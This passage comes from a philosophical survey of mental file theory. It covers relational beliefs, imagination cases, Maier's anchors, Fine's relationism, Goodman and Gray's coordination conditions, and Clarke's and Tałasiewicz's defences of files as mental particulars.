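Suppose Carol records her belief that Ann taught Bob only in Ann's file. Carol also believes that Bob is left-handed, and this is recorded in Bob's file. She can conclude at once that Ann taught someone left-handed. This inference trades on Bob's identity, so under the rule one file should contain both predicates, but one is in Ann's file and the other in Bob's. The same problem arises for Ann if Carol records the belief only in Bob's file. If Carol believes that Ann lives in Leeds, she should be able to conclude that someone who lives in Leeds taught Bob, but those two predicates are in different files.

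So Carol seems to need both entries, and Goodman and Gray ask whether these would be two independent states. If they were, she could lose one and keep the other, and it would be hard to say whether she still believed that Ann taught Bob. If she learned that Ann's pupil was really Ben, she would have to correct Ann's file, delete an entry from Bob's and add one to Ben's. A belief that Ann introduced Bob to Dan would need three entries, which she would have to keep consistent.

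In such cases, Strawson's machine wrote a cross-reference on each card. A tidier version would keep a single record of the teaching that both files point to. Recanati, who discussed the problem in his book and credited it to Goodsell, has also shown interest in using Pryor's graphs to represent relations. In a graph, one line runs from Ann's point to Bob's, and Carol can start from either end.

These replies give up containment for relational beliefs. A record that two files point to is no more inside one than the other, and a line between two points is inside neither. Storing the belief in both files doesn't preserve containment either. The word "Bob" on Ann's card has to be about the same person as Bob's card, and something other than being in the same file must make it so, such as a repeated symbol or a link. I think this puzzle seriously weakens the container reading. It doesn't affect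 the particular reading, since a graph still has one lasting item for Ann and one for Bob.

### Wanting to see Hesperus

Most published examples of trading on identity are deductions, but Goodman and Gray argue that practical reasoning also trades on identity. Thales stayed indoors because his wish and his belief were not coordinated. A woman who believes that Hesperus is visible and wants to see Hesperus needs no further premise to intend to look at the sky.

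If being in one file explains this, the file must contain some part of the desire. Yet on the usual account, having a predicate in a file means believing it is true of the object the file is about. If she entered "I am seeing it" in her Hesperus file, she would believe she could already see the planet and would have no reason to look up.

A file theorist can divide the file into a section for what the thinker believes and a section for what she wants. "Is visible" goes in the first section and "I am seeing it" in the second. Both are in one file, and the rule holds. Hospital folders work like this, with test results on one page and the patient's wishes on another. But then which attitude the thinker has depends on the section, and being in the file is no longer enough to determine it.

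Alternatively, the theorist can leave desires out of files and say that the thinker uses her Hesperus file, as she would use a name, to have a desire about Hesperus. Her belief and desire then combine because the same file is a part of both. This reply is simpler, but it does not involve containment, and it would explain equally well how two beliefs combine.

Goodman and Gray trace these difficulties to two conflicting demands on files. A file that serves as a concept should be usable in any attitude and with any predicate, including relational ones. But a file is also supposed to be a cluster of beliefs, which gives belief a special place among the attitudes. They expect repairs to the container picture to lead towards a theory in which files have no real role.

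### Imagining that Clemens is famous

Ninan presents the case that is hardest to explain with entries in files. Lucy does not realise that Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain, and she imagines a scenario in which Clemens is famous and Twain is not. She isn't imagining that one man is both famous and not famous, so we need two modes of presentation to describe what she imagines, as we did for Thales's beliefs about Venus. If modes of presentation are files, her imagining must involve both her Clemens file and her Twain file.

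Suppose Lucy believes that Clemens is not famous but imagines that he is. Her Clemens file contains "is not famous", and this entry determines what she believes about him but can't determine what she imagines. Ninan asks why a file's entries should determine the content of a belief that involves the file but not the content of an imagining that involves it.

He suggests that Recanati might divide Lucy's mind into boxes for belief, desire, imagination and so on. The belief box would contain a Clemens file with the entry "is not famous", and the imagination box would contain another with the entry "is famous", perhaps linked to the first. The entries in the belief box would then be irrelevant to what she imagines.

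Suppose Lucy believes that Clemens lives next door and is not famous, and she imagines that he is famous and that reporters have come to his house. She will probably imagine the reporters next door, so the link between her belief file and her imagination file must let the imagining draw on the belief file. But it must keep "is not famous" out of the imagining, and it must keep what she imagines from becoming a belief. It also can't be the link that joins two files when a thinker accepts an identity statement, because Lucy was imagining Clemens from the start and didn't have to discover that the man was Clemens. So her two Clemens files must be coordinated, and the rule that coordination requires a single file has to change.

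Ninan sees another drawback. Recanati characterises a file as a representation whose primary function is to store information about an object. On the suggestion about boxes, this is true only of files in the belief box, and files in the other boxes must have some different function. Ninan does not think this refutes the theory, but he says it may push "an already elusive metaphor further out of reach".

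Recanati's 2013 remarks on fiction suggest an answer, although he made them to defend his claim about epistemically rewarding relations. Someone who reads *Madame Bovary* uses a file as if she were in contact with Emma Bovary and gathering facts about her. Recanati holds that this pretence depends on the ordinary use of files, since there would be nothing to simulate if nobody used files to keep track of real people. Storing information can then be the primary function of files without being their only one. This explains why the things in the imagination box might deserve the name "file", but not how the two Clemens files exchange entries. In a 2015 reply that addressed Lucy's case directly, Recanati counted an arrangement like Ninan's boxes among the viable solutions and explained the link by extending a device he had introduced for thinking about other people's thoughts.

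### Files that stand for other people's files

Suppose Carol knows that Clemens is Twain and is tracking what Lucy thinks. One file on the author is enough for Carol's own beliefs, but it can't represent Lucy's view that Twain is famous and Clemens is not. *Empty Singular Terms in the Mental-File Framework* sets out Recanati's solution, the indexed file, which is a file in one person's mind that stands for a file in another's. Carol would have two, both marked as Lucy's. When Carol enters "is not famous" in the one for Clemens, she records something she takes Lucy to believe, without having to believe it herself.

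Indexed files also explain how people can talk about things they know do not exist. A father who tells his daughter that Santa Claus will come tonight can use an indexed file that stands for her file on Santa Claus, and need not have an ordinary one of his own. Recanati calls this use of files "derived" because indexed files presuppose the ordinary files they represent.

The same device would mark Lucy's second Clemens file as belonging to the scenario she is imagining. The mark on each file would then determine whether its entries count as believed, attributed to someone else or imagined. A container theorist can coherently adopt this system. But as with dividing the card into sections, we could no longer tell what a thinker's attitude to a predicate is just from knowing that it is in a file.

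### Maier's anchors

Emar Maier, a philosopher of language, gave a more exact answer to Ninan in 2016. He used Discourse Representation Theory, a formal system that the linguist Hans Kamp developed to describe how hearers build up information over a conversation. When a speaker says "A woman is standing outside", the hearer introduces a variable x and records two conditions, that x is a woman and that x is standing outside. If the speaker adds "She's smoking", the hearer records another condition on x. Kamp later extended the system to describe people's mental states.

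In Maier's version, such a description has anchors and separate boxes for belief, desire, imagination and other attitudes. An anchor, his counterpart of a mental file, introduces a variable for a thing and records how the thinker is in touch with it. The boxes then use that variable. In one of his examples, a man finds an envelope in his pigeonhole, believes that it is junk mail, and hopes that it is a letter accepting his grant application. The anchor introduces x as an envelope that he sees. "x is junk mail" goes in the belief box and "x is a letter of acceptance" in the desire box. The belief and the hope are about the same envelope because they share a variable.

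Lucy has two anchors, x for the man she knows as Twain and y for the man she knows as Clemens. Her belief box contains "x is famous" and "y is not famous", and her imagination box contains "x is not famous" and "y is famous". Although x and y stand for the same man, neither her beliefs nor her imaginings are incoherent as a result, as in any Frege case.

Maier also deals with a harder case from Ninan, in which Ralph sees a man for the first time and imagines never having seen him. The anchor introduces the man as someone Ralph sees. If that condition carried over into what Ralph imagines, he would be imagining a man he both sees and has never seen. In Maier's semantics, the anchor picks out the man in each situation that fits Ralph's beliefs, and the imagining is then about that man without requiring that Ralph see him. The same step prevents a desire about an envelope from including a desire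 to be looking at it.

Maier claims that his anchors fit the characterisation Ninan thought was at risk, because their primary function is to carry information about objects. They do fit it, but an anchor carries much less information than one of Recanati's files. It records how the thinker is in contact with the object, and the belief that the envelope is junk mail depends on the anchor without being in it. Maier leaves open where to draw the line, for instance whether "is white" belongs in the anchor or in the belief box. His definitions specify when a set of boxes correctly describes what someone believes, wants and imagines, but they do not require anything in the person's head to be structured as boxes. The system can therefore be accurate on the pattern reading as well as on stronger ones.

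Part of Ninan's objection applies even if files are not containers. Recanati sorts files by how a thinker gains information, and gaining information results in beliefs. A theorist who replaces cards with points in a graph still has to explain why an item that serves desire and imagination as much as belief should get its reference from the sources of belief. One reply, suggested by Maier's system, is that a person has to be in touch with a thing before she can want or imagine anything about it in particular, and she believes the information she gains through that contact. On this view, belief comes first because it accompanies the contact that the other attitudes rely on. Goodman and Gray also give belief a special place, but they try to justify this without positing files.

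## Can what files explain be explained without files?

Goodman and Gray raise the puzzles about containment as part of a larger attempt to keep file theory's explanations but restate them without mentioning files. They are ambivalent about the theory but are not trying to refute it, since they assume it has enough in its favour for its best version to be worth finding. Their slogan is that the theory is committed to mental filing but not to mental files. If they are right, the image reading gains much of the support it needs, because explanations that mention files will have counterparts that explain as much without them. Their argument covers only Recanati's version of the theory and explanations of trading on identity, not the files that vision scientists and linguists describe.

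### From a shared file to a relation between thoughts

When file theorists say that a thinker "can" trade on identity within one file, they might mean that she is able to or that she is entitled to. A teacher who knows that his student is left-handed and that she comes from Ottumwa may be too tired to put these facts together, though he is entitled to. Thales might carelessly conclude that something is both bright and large without being entitled to that conclusion.

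Goodman and Gray think that sameness of file should explain the entitlement, which they call a rational permission. A thinker has or lacks this permission when she draws the inference, so only what shares a file at that moment matters. Recanati accepts this restriction. How files last over time is then a separate question, which Goodman and Gray took up in a 2024 sequel.

The argument about what entitles a thinker to draw an inference starts with a single premise. Smith believes that Twain is an author, and Jones has no such belief about anyone. Smith is entitled to conclude that someone has written a book, and Jones isn't, because Smith's belief represents Twain as an author. In a second case, Smith and Jones both believe of Twain that he is an author and that he comes from Connecticut. Smith would express both beliefs with the name "Twain", while Jones would use "Twain" for one and "Clemens"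 for the other. Smith is entitled to conclude that some author comes from Connecticut, but Jones, who is in a Frege case, may not be.

Goodman and Gray find it bizarre to suppose that whether Smith may draw an inference depends on what she represents when the inference has one premise, but on something quite different, such as how her mind stores beliefs, when it has two. They conclude that Smith and Jones represent Twain differently. Smith represents the author and the man from Connecticut as the same.

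Presupposing that two thoughts are about the same person is different from believing that they are. Gray explains in *Relational Approaches to Frege's Puzzle* that someone who says "Zimmerman is Dylan" asserts an identity, whereas someone who thinks that Dylan wrote one song and that Dylan wrote another presupposes that the same person wrote both. Given Campbell's regress, assertions of identity could not replace presuppositions of identity in every case.

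On Frege's account, each of Smith's thoughts has a sense, his term for a mode of presentation, and has that sense whatever else she thinks. Her two thoughts are coordinated because they have the same sense. Coordination would then be like two people sharing a birthday, which follows from facts about each of them separately.

Relationists deny this, and Goodman and Gray explain why with a comparison to chess. Describing how Smith is playing without mentioning Jones, and how Jones is playing without mentioning Smith, doesn't entail that they are playing each other. Whatever makes it true that they are isn't just a fact about Smith plus a fact about Jones. Similarly, relationists hold that no separate descriptions of Smith's belief about authorship and her belief about Connecticut would entail that the beliefs are coordinated.

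The philosopher Kit Fine developed this view in *Semantic Relationism* (2007). He starts from a puzzle about algebra, which Gray sets out. The formulas x > 0 and y > 0 mean the same, since the choice of letter is arbitrary, so x and y seem to have the same meaning. Replacing one with the other should then make no difference, but x > x is true of no number, while x > y is true of many pairs of numbers. Fine answers that x and y have the same meaning individually, and that the difference comes from a relation between occurrences of the letters. Both occurrences of x in x > x must take the same value, but x and y in x > y need not.

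He applies this idea to names by distinguishing what the rules of a language require from what follows from those rules. The rules may require "Hesperus" to refer to Venus and "Phosphorus" to refer to Venus without requiring that the two names refer to the same thing. It follows logically that they do, but someone can understand both names without knowing it. The rules do require two occurrences of "Hesperus" to refer to the same thing.

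For a stretch of thought or speech, Fine gives a list of what it attributes to which things, along with a grouping of the places where each thing appears. Gray applies this to three sentences: (1) "Zimmerman was born in Minnesota", (2) "Dylan was born in Minnesota" and (3) "Dylan is a folk singer". Sentences 1 and 2 contribute the same item to the list, because Zimmerman is Dylan. The grouping is

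{{Dylan₁}, {Dylan₂, Dylan₃}}

where the subscripts give the sentences in which he appears. It indicates that a hearer may combine sentences 2 and 3 to conclude that a folk singer came from Minnesota, but may not use sentence 1 in the same way. The list alone would not reveal this.

A file theorist could use the chess comparison to support her own view. Suppose that Smith is playing in a particular game, G, and that Jones is also playing in G. Each of these is a fact about one player, and together they entail that the two are playing each other. Likewise, if Smith's belief about authorship and her belief about Connecticut are both in file A, the beliefs are coordinated. A file would then play the role that Frege gave to senses, as a feature that each thought has on its own.

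### Exchanging the contents of two files

Goodman and Gray reject this with an argument that begins with a filing cabinet in which each file holds cards about one person. If someone swaps the cards in the top drawer with those in the bottom drawer, the cabinet still contains exactly the same information. That information depends on which cards are together, not on which drawer they are in.

They then ask whether minds are any different. Suppose that Smith has made Jones's mistake and has two files on Twain. File A contains "has the name 'Twain'" and "comes from Connecticut", and file B contains "has the name 'Clemens'" and "comes from Connecticut". Smith may conclude that someone named "Twain" comes from Connecticut, and that someone named "Clemens" does, but not that anyone has both names. If the two files swap contents, she may still draw exactly the same conclusions, and she has the same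 reasons for acting.

So whether a given thought is in A or in B makes no difference to how Smith represents Twain. All that matters is which thoughts are filed together. Goodman and Gray conclude that files, if they exist, do not play the role of Fregean senses.

Gray says that Fine, Richard Heck and James Pryor had already used this kind of argument against Frege. If senses are real features of thoughts, swapping the senses of two bodies of thought while keeping their coordination the same should change how the thinker reasons or acts, but it is hard to say what would change.

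Pinillos, in *Coreference and Meaning*, finds a similar problem in linguistics. Take "John loves Mary but she doesn't love him back". To explain why "John" goes with "him" and "Mary" with "she", a linguist might assign the first pair to the variable x and the second to y. The reverse would work equally well, and Pinillos cannot see what would count as a reason to choose one over the other. He proposes treating a variable in a sentence as nothing more than a set of related positions.

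The swap test weakens one argument for mental files, Recanati's argument from the woman who mistakes one moth for two. A relationist can say that her thoughts fall into two groups, with coordination inside each group and none between them. But the test does not show that there are no files. The drawers of a cabinet are real although swapping their contents makes no difference, and a mind might keep thoughts together by means of individual items whose identities don't matter.

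Exchanging the contents of two files would matter, though, if one of them were the SELF file. The man who sees burning trousers in a mirror has a SELF file and a file on the man he sees. If the contents of these files were swapped, he would think that his own trousers were on fire and act accordingly. Goodman and Gray accept that a file's type affects what it is rational to do, but they reply that type cannot explain coordination, because a person may have two files of the same type on one object, as the woman with the moth does.

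This defends their claim about coordination, but the pattern of co-filing still does not capture something about "I" thoughts. Gray limits the swap test to third-person thoughts that do not depend on picking something out in perception. In *Minimal Fregeanism*, Gray (2021) goes on to favour an account of Frege cases with both relationist and Fregean elements.

### Two conditions in place of a file

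Chess players are opponents because of something they have done, and something should likewise make two thoughts coordinated. Philosophers call the question of what makes them coordinated "metasemantic" because it concerns what gives a mental state its meaning. A file theorist can answer that the thoughts share a file. Goodman and Gray appeal instead to what the thinker tends to do with her thoughts and how she takes in new information.

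They describe two conditions that coordination has to meet. Let a and b be object representations, the parts of two thoughts that stand for a thing, such as the part of each of Smith's beliefs that stands for Twain. The condition they call TIF, for "trading on identity functional aspect", is this:

TIF(a, b) means that, other things being equal, the thinker would trade on the identity of a and b if an occasion to do so arose.

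An occasion is a situation in which combining the thoughts would serve one of the thinker's purposes and she is aware that they are relevant. Suppose a birdwatcher follows a bird across the sky, notices its yellow bill and then its graduated tail, and wonders whether any birds have both. If she thinks, "I just saw a bird with a yellow bill, and I just saw a bird with a graduated tail, but I can't answer this," her thoughts are probably not coordinated, though something might have blocked a disposition to combine them. Goodman and Gray support the condition with a principle of charity. It would be uncharitable to credit someone with thoughts that license a simple inference if she never draws it when it would help her.

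The other condition, ERF, brings in Recanati's epistemically rewarding relations, such as seeing a thing or knowing its name:

ERF(a, b) means that there is an epistemically rewarding relation R such that, for every new representation c that R delivers, TIF(c, a) and TIF(c, b) hold, other things being equal.

In short, there must be some channel of information whose future deliveries the thinker is disposed to combine with both a and b. Perry's teacher believes that his student is short and that she comes from Ottumwa, and he can recognise her. If he recognises her tomorrow and sees that she is limping, he will be ready to conclude that someone short is limping and that someone from Ottumwa is limping. His ability to recognise her is the relation R that the condition requires. It doesn't matter that he saw how tall she is and read about Ottumwa in her records, because the condition concerns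 how he will treat new information and not how he got the old. Goodman and Gray then put the two conditions together:

a and b are coordinated only if TIF(a, b) and ERF(a, b).

Goodman and Gray motivate ERF with an imaginary creature that sorts incoming information into piles at random. The creature readily combines information in the same pile, so some of its representations satisfy TIF. If it has ten piles, any two pieces of information have a one-in-ten chance of landing in the same pile, whether or not they are about the same bird. When it correctly concludes that some bird has a yellow bill and a graduated tail, it is just lucky. Goodman and Gray hold that such a creature has no coordinated thoughts, because nothing about its sorting makes its inferences rational.

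One could instead say that the creature does represent things as the same but is not entitled to. People who confuse two strangers sometimes combine facts about them, and it seems natural to say that they mistakenly think of the two as one person. On this view, ERF describes what makes coordination reasonable, and TIF is closer to describing what coordination is. Goodman and Gray cannot easily accept this division, because they define coordination as the relation that permits a thinker to trade on identity, and the creature has no such permission.

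ERF also explains why belief should have a special place among attitudes, a question Ninan raises. Desires and imaginings can stand in an epistemically rewarding relation, but the new information it provides comes as beliefs, or states much like them. For example, a wish to see Hesperus can be coordinated with a belief about Hesperus, and the condition then requires that new beliefs about the planet would combine with both.

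### What the restatement gains

Carol's belief that Ann taught Bob no longer poses a storage problem. It is one belief containing a representation of Ann, coordinated with the one in her belief that Ann lives in Leeds, and a representation of Bob, coordinated with the one in her belief that he is left-handed. She has no duplicate entries to keep consistent. Woodfield's circle also disappears, because a relation between beliefs neither contains them nor is part of them in the way a name is. Combining a belief and a desire about Hesperus requires no special section in a file, because coordination can hold between attitudes of different kinds.

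These gains are evidence against the view that files are containers, but they do not favour the relational account over every theory with mental particulars. As Goodman and Gray acknowledge, Pryor's graphs also handle relational beliefs.

A more distinctive advantage concerns transitivity. Being in the same file is a transitive relation, which means that if h is in the same file as t, and t is in the same file as p, then h is in the same file as p. Pinillos argues that coordination is not always transitive.

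In one example, a speaker recalls debating whether to investigate both Hesperus and Phosphorus. When the team got evidence of their true identity, she says, "we immediately sent probes there". Anyone who understands her knows that "there" stands for the same thing as "Hesperus", and the same thing as "Phosphorus", if these expressions stand for anything. But a hearer can fully understand her and still doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. So "there" is coordinated with each name, but the names are not coordinated with each other. No assignment of the three expressions to files reproduces this pattern.

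The two conditions allow this pattern if one representation can depend on more than one channel of information. Suppose the speaker's thoughts about Hesperus rest on a relation R₁, and her thoughts about Phosphorus on another relation R₂. Her thought about where the probes went rests on both, so it shares R₁ with the Hesperus thoughts and R₂ with the Phosphorus thoughts, though those two groups share no relation with each other. A theorist who wants transitivity can require coordinated representations to share all their epistemically rewarding relations instead of at least one. Goodman and Gray do not regard Pinillos's sentence as decisive, but they argue that file theory rules the pattern out before anyone has looked at the evidence.

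A defender of files has a reasonable reply, which depends on how strictly one defines coordination. *Coordination* (García-Carpintero 2025) describes Recanati's distinction between weak and strong coordination. Two expressions are weakly coordinated when someone who understands them knows that, if both refer, they refer to the same thing. They are strongly coordinated when she knows that, if either refers, both refer to the same thing.

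If Hesperus and Phosphorus were different planets, "Hesperus" would still refer, but "there" would fail to pick out one place. A hearer who doubts the identity therefore cannot know that if "Hesperus" refers, "there" refers to the same thing. "There" is only weakly coordinated with either name, so the example does not show that strong coordination is non-transitive. Recanati accepts that weak coordination is non-transitive and uses ordinary files to explain strong coordination within one mind at one time.

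Gray describes a two-person case that avoids the difficulty with "there". Peter has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman but does not realise that they are one man. His friend Masha knows that they are. Peter and Masha agree that Paderewski is musical and that he is a statesman, so each of Peter's beliefs is coordinated with one of Masha's. Masha's two beliefs are coordinated with each other, but Peter's are not. This is a good reason to think that coordination between people is intransitive. It is less damaging to file theory than it looks, because a mental file belongs to one person, and a theorist already needs something besides sameness of file to connect two people's thoughts.

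### Does coordination belong to what a person represents?

Smith and Jones's argument depends on the claim that a two-premise inference must be licensed by the same kind of thing as a one-premise inference. Elementary logic gives some reason to doubt this. To infer "something is F" from "Fa", one needs only the meaning of "Fa". To infer "something is both F and G" from "Fa" and "Ga", one also relies on a fact about the symbols, that "a" appears in both premises. If thoughts have something like symbols, it would not be bizarre for two-premise inferences to need a different kind of explanation.

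Heck and Pryor hold a view of this sort, which Gray calls formal relationism. They take coordination to be a relation between the vehicles of thought, meaning whatever in the mind carries the content, and not part of the content itself. One drawback is that two beliefs with exactly the same content can then play different parts in explaining what a rational person does, so reasons are not wholly a matter of content. Fine makes coordination part of content, but then what Smith thinks overall no longer follows from what she thinks in each of her beliefs taken separately, because Jones could have two beliefs that match hers one by one but are coordinated differently. This conflicts with the assumption, made by many theories of meaning, that the meaning of a whole depends only on its parts and how they fit together.

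Goodman and Gray try to remain neutral between these options, and they concede that the vagueness of "representational" makes the relationist claim hard to evaluate. This vagueness affects some of their conclusions more than others. Coordination may still be a relation if it holds between symbols. But if two thoughts are coordinated because a mental symbol recurs in them, then an item in the mind is part of the explanation, even if "file" is the wrong word for it.

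García-Carpintero defends a third position, agreeing that coordination belongs to what speakers represent but explaining it through presupposition, in the spirit of Frege. Someone who says "It was John who stole the camera" takes for granted that somebody stole it, though she ultimately conveys no more than "John stole the camera" would. On his account, two expressions are coordinated if and only if they jointly trigger the presupposition that they refer to the same thing, if either of them refers. When "he" picks up an earlier use of "Smith", the speaker presupposes that "he" stands for the male whom "Smith" picked out. Expressions with different modes of presentation can still be coordinated, so this version of Frege's view does not equate coordination with sameness of sense.

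Pinillos had already objected that presupposing is too weak, because conversational partners often take for granted things they don't know, while anyone who fully understands "Smith" and "he" in such a sentence knows that they stand for one man if they stand for anyone. García-Carpintero replies that presupposing has a norm, much as asserting does, and that in ordinary cases speakers ought to presuppose only what they commonly know.

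A speaker can violate that norm. In an example from Krista Lawlor, Wally points to Udo and says that he needs a haircut, and Zach agrees, "He sure does", while looking at somebody else. Zach's "he" is presented as referring to the man Wally meant, but on one plausible diagnosis it refers to the other man. García-Carpintero allows that words can be coordinated in such a case even though they refer to different people, whereas Goodman and Gray assume that coordinated representations always refer to the same thing.

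His account also has to avoid Campbell's regress. If a presupposition about "he" connects two thoughts, something has to connect that presupposition with the speaker's assertion. García-Carpintero answers that in "He is hungry", the same utterance of "he" stands for the person both in what the speaker asserts and in what she presupposes. He grants that coordination then ultimately rests on the identity of a vehicle, but maintains that an explanation in terms of presupposition is still necessary.

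In thought there is no spoken word to do this. García-Carpintero suggests that background beliefs could take the place of linguistic presuppositions, but some mental item would presumably have to play the part of the single word, so an account without files may still need a shared item in the mind. He regards talk of files as either a useful metaphor or a hypothesis about mechanisms beneath conscious reasoning. He agrees with Goodman and Gray that coordination partly concerns what it is rational for a person to infer, so he thinks files cannot fully explain it even if the hypothesis is true.

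### Vulcan, burglars and the missing mechanism

Le Verrier could believe that Vulcan was small and that Vulcan was hot, and he could combine these beliefs as readily as beliefs about Neptune. Goodman and Gray assume that coordinated representations have an object in common, but Vulcan does not exist, so Le Verrier's beliefs have no common object and he stood in no epistemically rewarding relation to the planet. Pinillos points out a similar problem for Fine's requirement that two expressions refer to the same thing. A man who wrongly thinks there is a scorpion in his room may say that it is angry and that he (the scorpion) is going to sting him. The two expressions for the scorpion are related just as "Smith" and "he" are, though neither refers to anything. Pinillos therefore introduces a basic link between expressions and adds an axiom that linked expressions refer to the same thing if they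 refer at all.

Goodman and Gray mention the problem in a note and say that their account would need a substitute for the epistemic relation that does not require an existing object. For Vulcan, the substitute might be the chain of speakers that leads back to Le Verrier's introduction of the name. An astronomer would combine new reports that reached him along this chain with his existing Vulcan beliefs, and TIF and ERF could then apply much as before. But the reports would then belong together because of where they came from, and the account would no longer explain why combining them is a way of tracking a real thing. The problem is initially easier for file theorists, since a file can lack a referent and still be one file, although Recanati also has to say what relation such a file is based on.

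It is also unclear which relations count as epistemically rewarding. Goodman and Gray describe them roughly as relations that, in normal circumstances, produce beliefs about the same object, and they admit that nobody has given a general account of normal circumstances. Their examples are perceptual tracking, memory of a perceptual encounter, the ability to recognise something, competence with a name, and knowledge of a descriptive condition that applies to the object.

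The last example matters for the detective who knows the Elm Street burglar only by description. She is entitled to combine her notes on this burglar, so her thoughts should count as coordinated. If knowing a description is an epistemically rewarding relation, they do, but then almost any organised body of thought meets ERF and the condition excludes little besides random sorting. If it is not, ERF wrongly excludes her. Goodman and Gray say it isn't obvious that every coordinated body of attitudes has a substantive epistemic link to its object. They consider this a difficulty for file theory that their restatement makes easier to see, and it certainly applies to Recanati's files too.

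Finally, the two conditions are necessary for coordination, but Goodman and Gray do not claim that they are sufficient. They describe what a thinker would do without specifying what in her mind makes her do it. Perry's teacher would meet them whether his mind used a card, a graph or a repeated symbol for his student. The restatement therefore removes files from the explanation of why his inferences are rational, at least for thoughts he has at one time that are not about himself. A lasting item in his mind could still produce his dispositions, and Tałasiewicz (2022), in *Files are mental particulars*, and Clarke argue that file theorists should keep such an item.

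## How do defenders of real files answer?

Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, bases his defence of files on the question that Goodman and Gray leave open: what in a thinker's mind makes her combine her thoughts? He agrees with much of their criticism of Recanati and gives up several parts of Recanati's theory, but insists that files are items in the mind that have effects.

### Clarke's argument from dispositions

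Clarke starts from a thinker's tendencies to trade on identity, which he calls identity-presupposing dispositions. In his example, a woman wonders whether all dogs like going out in the rain. She knows that Honey is a dog, and when someone tells her that Honey hates the rain, she concludes that at least one dog hates it.

To judge whether she may presuppose sameness in this way, we can ask whether the presupposition is closely enough connected to the facts and whether she has taken enough care. Clarke points out that both questions concern a disposition she already has. If she had no tendency to combine the two thoughts, there would be nothing to assess. A theory of when such inferences are permissible therefore takes the dispositions for granted, and he thinks it would be better if it also explained where they come from.

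He proposes that something with "file structure" causes them. File structure has three elements: an object, a collection of categories that can grow and change, and an association between them. Because of the association, anyone using the object would answer "at least one" if asked "How many things fall into all these categories?" A cardboard folder of papers has this structure because a clerk takes all its papers to concern one case. In a mind, the object is some item in the cognitive system, the categories are predicates such as "is a dog" and "hates the rain", and the association is whatever makes the mind combine these predicates in inference. The association need not be containment, and it can carry the force of a desire, a fear or a degree of confidence as well as a belief.

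Clarke then argues that if there were no such files, people would either lack these dispositions or have them without any cause. The first is obviously false and the second leaves the dispositions unexplained, so he concludes that there are files. He leaves open what they are made of, much as one can describe a database without knowing what machine it runs on.

Recanati's files group information and also serve as the mind's names for things, but Clarke's files only group information and do not refer to anything. Separate representations stand for the dog, and the file ensures only that the predicates all apply to the same thing, whatever it is. This avoids Woodfield's puzzle about files and beliefs containing each other, because a file that is not a concept is not part of any belief. Clarke thus arrives at the particular reading, on which a file is an item that causes the pattern, without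 needing literal containers.

### Does a file make coordination unnecessary?

Clarke thinks that anyone who accepts files can explain why these inferences are permissible without appealing to coordination. Besides files, the thinker needs only a tendency to check whether her inferences are going wrong, which a rational person has anyway. Clarke borrows this idea from Krista Lawlor, who calls such tendencies file-maintenance dispositions.

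If Perry's teacher infers that his student is at home ill and then sees her in the corridor, he may drop a belief or, if the conflict is serious enough, give up the whole file and sort his beliefs about her into new ones. Clarke counts the inferences of a thinker who checks carefully as safe, because she would not easily go on combining beliefs about two different people, and as responsible, because she would respond to signs of a mistake. Here he also disagrees with Recanati, who holds that having the beliefs in one file is enough to license the inference.

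Clarke also argues that if coordination does not follow from this combination of file and checking, it is not enough to make an inference permissible. If it does follow, it makes the thinker no more rational than she already was. He does not deny that coordination exists, and allows that it may matter for interpreting nouns and variables in language.

The second half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. A ball is round because of how its atoms are arranged, yet its roundness still explains why it rolls. Goodman and Gray could likewise say that a thinker's dispositions make her thoughts coordinated, and that this coordination explains why she may combine them.

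Clarke has a better reply to their claim that one-premise and two-premise inferences must be licensed in the same way. Someone who infers "someone is an author" from "Twain is an author" does not have to treat two thoughts as being about one person. Someone who adds the premise that Twain comes from Connecticut does have to, and we can ask whether she is right. That question does not arise with one premise, so its answer may involve something else, such as how she manages her thoughts. This removes one reason for making coordination part of content. But it doesn't settle whether a file or something else produces her dispositions, and a relationist could also accept Clarke's account.

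### Which comes first, the file or the source of information?

Recanati distinguishes files by the epistemically rewarding relations they rest on, and Goodman and Gray's condition ERF requires coordinated thoughts to share such a relation. Clarke gives these relations a secondary role. He uses Ruth Millikan's example of keeping track of a woman called Kate at a party. You glance away and find her face again, and you later hear her voice from the next room. You recognise her the next day, though you might not have in Singapore. Later, friends mention "Kate", and you know from context which Kate they mean.

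No single channel of information connects you to Kate the whole time you are following her. Which methods work depends on what kind of thing you are following, the surroundings, and what you already believe about both. Clarke concludes that people must have an organised view of the things around them before they can treat several channels as leading to the same thing. On his theory, files provide this organisation.

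He applies the same idea to Goodman and Gray's creature that sorts information into piles at random. Sorting carelessly is different from failing to check the results. He says a creature that sorted at random but then checked could still make some permissible inferences, though probably very few.

But checking for conflicts often fails to reveal a mixed file. The teacher who kept one card for two students, a psychology major and a cellist, would notice nothing odd, since one student could be both. To find the mistake, he would have to ask where each piece of information came from. Clarke allows for checks on sources, but if they are often the only checks that work, the relations are hardly secondary to whether an inference is permissible. His point that a thinker needs background knowledge to use those relations still holds.

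### Tałasiewicz's replies to the relationists

Tałasiewicz keeps more of Recanati's theory. In his account, files refer to things and are based on relations to them. He argues that the relationists' objections either do not apply to the theory or hold it to too high a standard.

He answers Woodfield's circle by saying that a file contains only predicates. For example, someone who believes that Plato and Aristotle were philosophers has the same predicate, "is a philosopher", in two files but has two different beliefs, so the files cannot contain the beliefs themselves.

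Tałasiewicz says that a thinker can combine a belief with a desire when she uses the same file in both, and this reply does not depend on containment. For someone who believes that Napoleon was dictatorial and wishes he hadn't been, one solution Tałasiewicz cites is Recanati's, which marks each entry in a single Napoleon file as believed or desired. Tałasiewicz accepts that containment is a metaphor, which puts him with the particular reading too.

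He sees no difficulty in recording a relational belief in two files, since the entries are not themselves beliefs. He also suggests that people might record it in only one. For example, his intellectual debt to Aristotle matters to his idea of himself but is not an important fact about Aristotle, so it might be only in his SELF file.

This suggestion could make file structure testable. If he is right, thinking about himself should bring the debt to mind more readily than thinking about Aristotle does. In their 2024 sequel, *Mental Filing, Continued…*, Goodman and Gray call the idea interesting and say it might justify positing file structure if true, but they complain that Tałasiewicz puts it in a footnote without evidence. They also note that double storage should have effects. For example, damage might destroy one copy of a belief and spare the other.

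### Swapped files and a single moth

In the swap test, two files exchange contents and nothing changes for the thinker. Tałasiewicz argues that files also differ in what he calls metadata: their type, their links to other files, and when and how the thinker opened them. For example, he opened his own Aristotle file in 1986 when he read a sentence in a textbook. Moving a file's contents to one of a different type can matter a great deal, because thoughts that had been about a particular man might then be about whoever fits some description.

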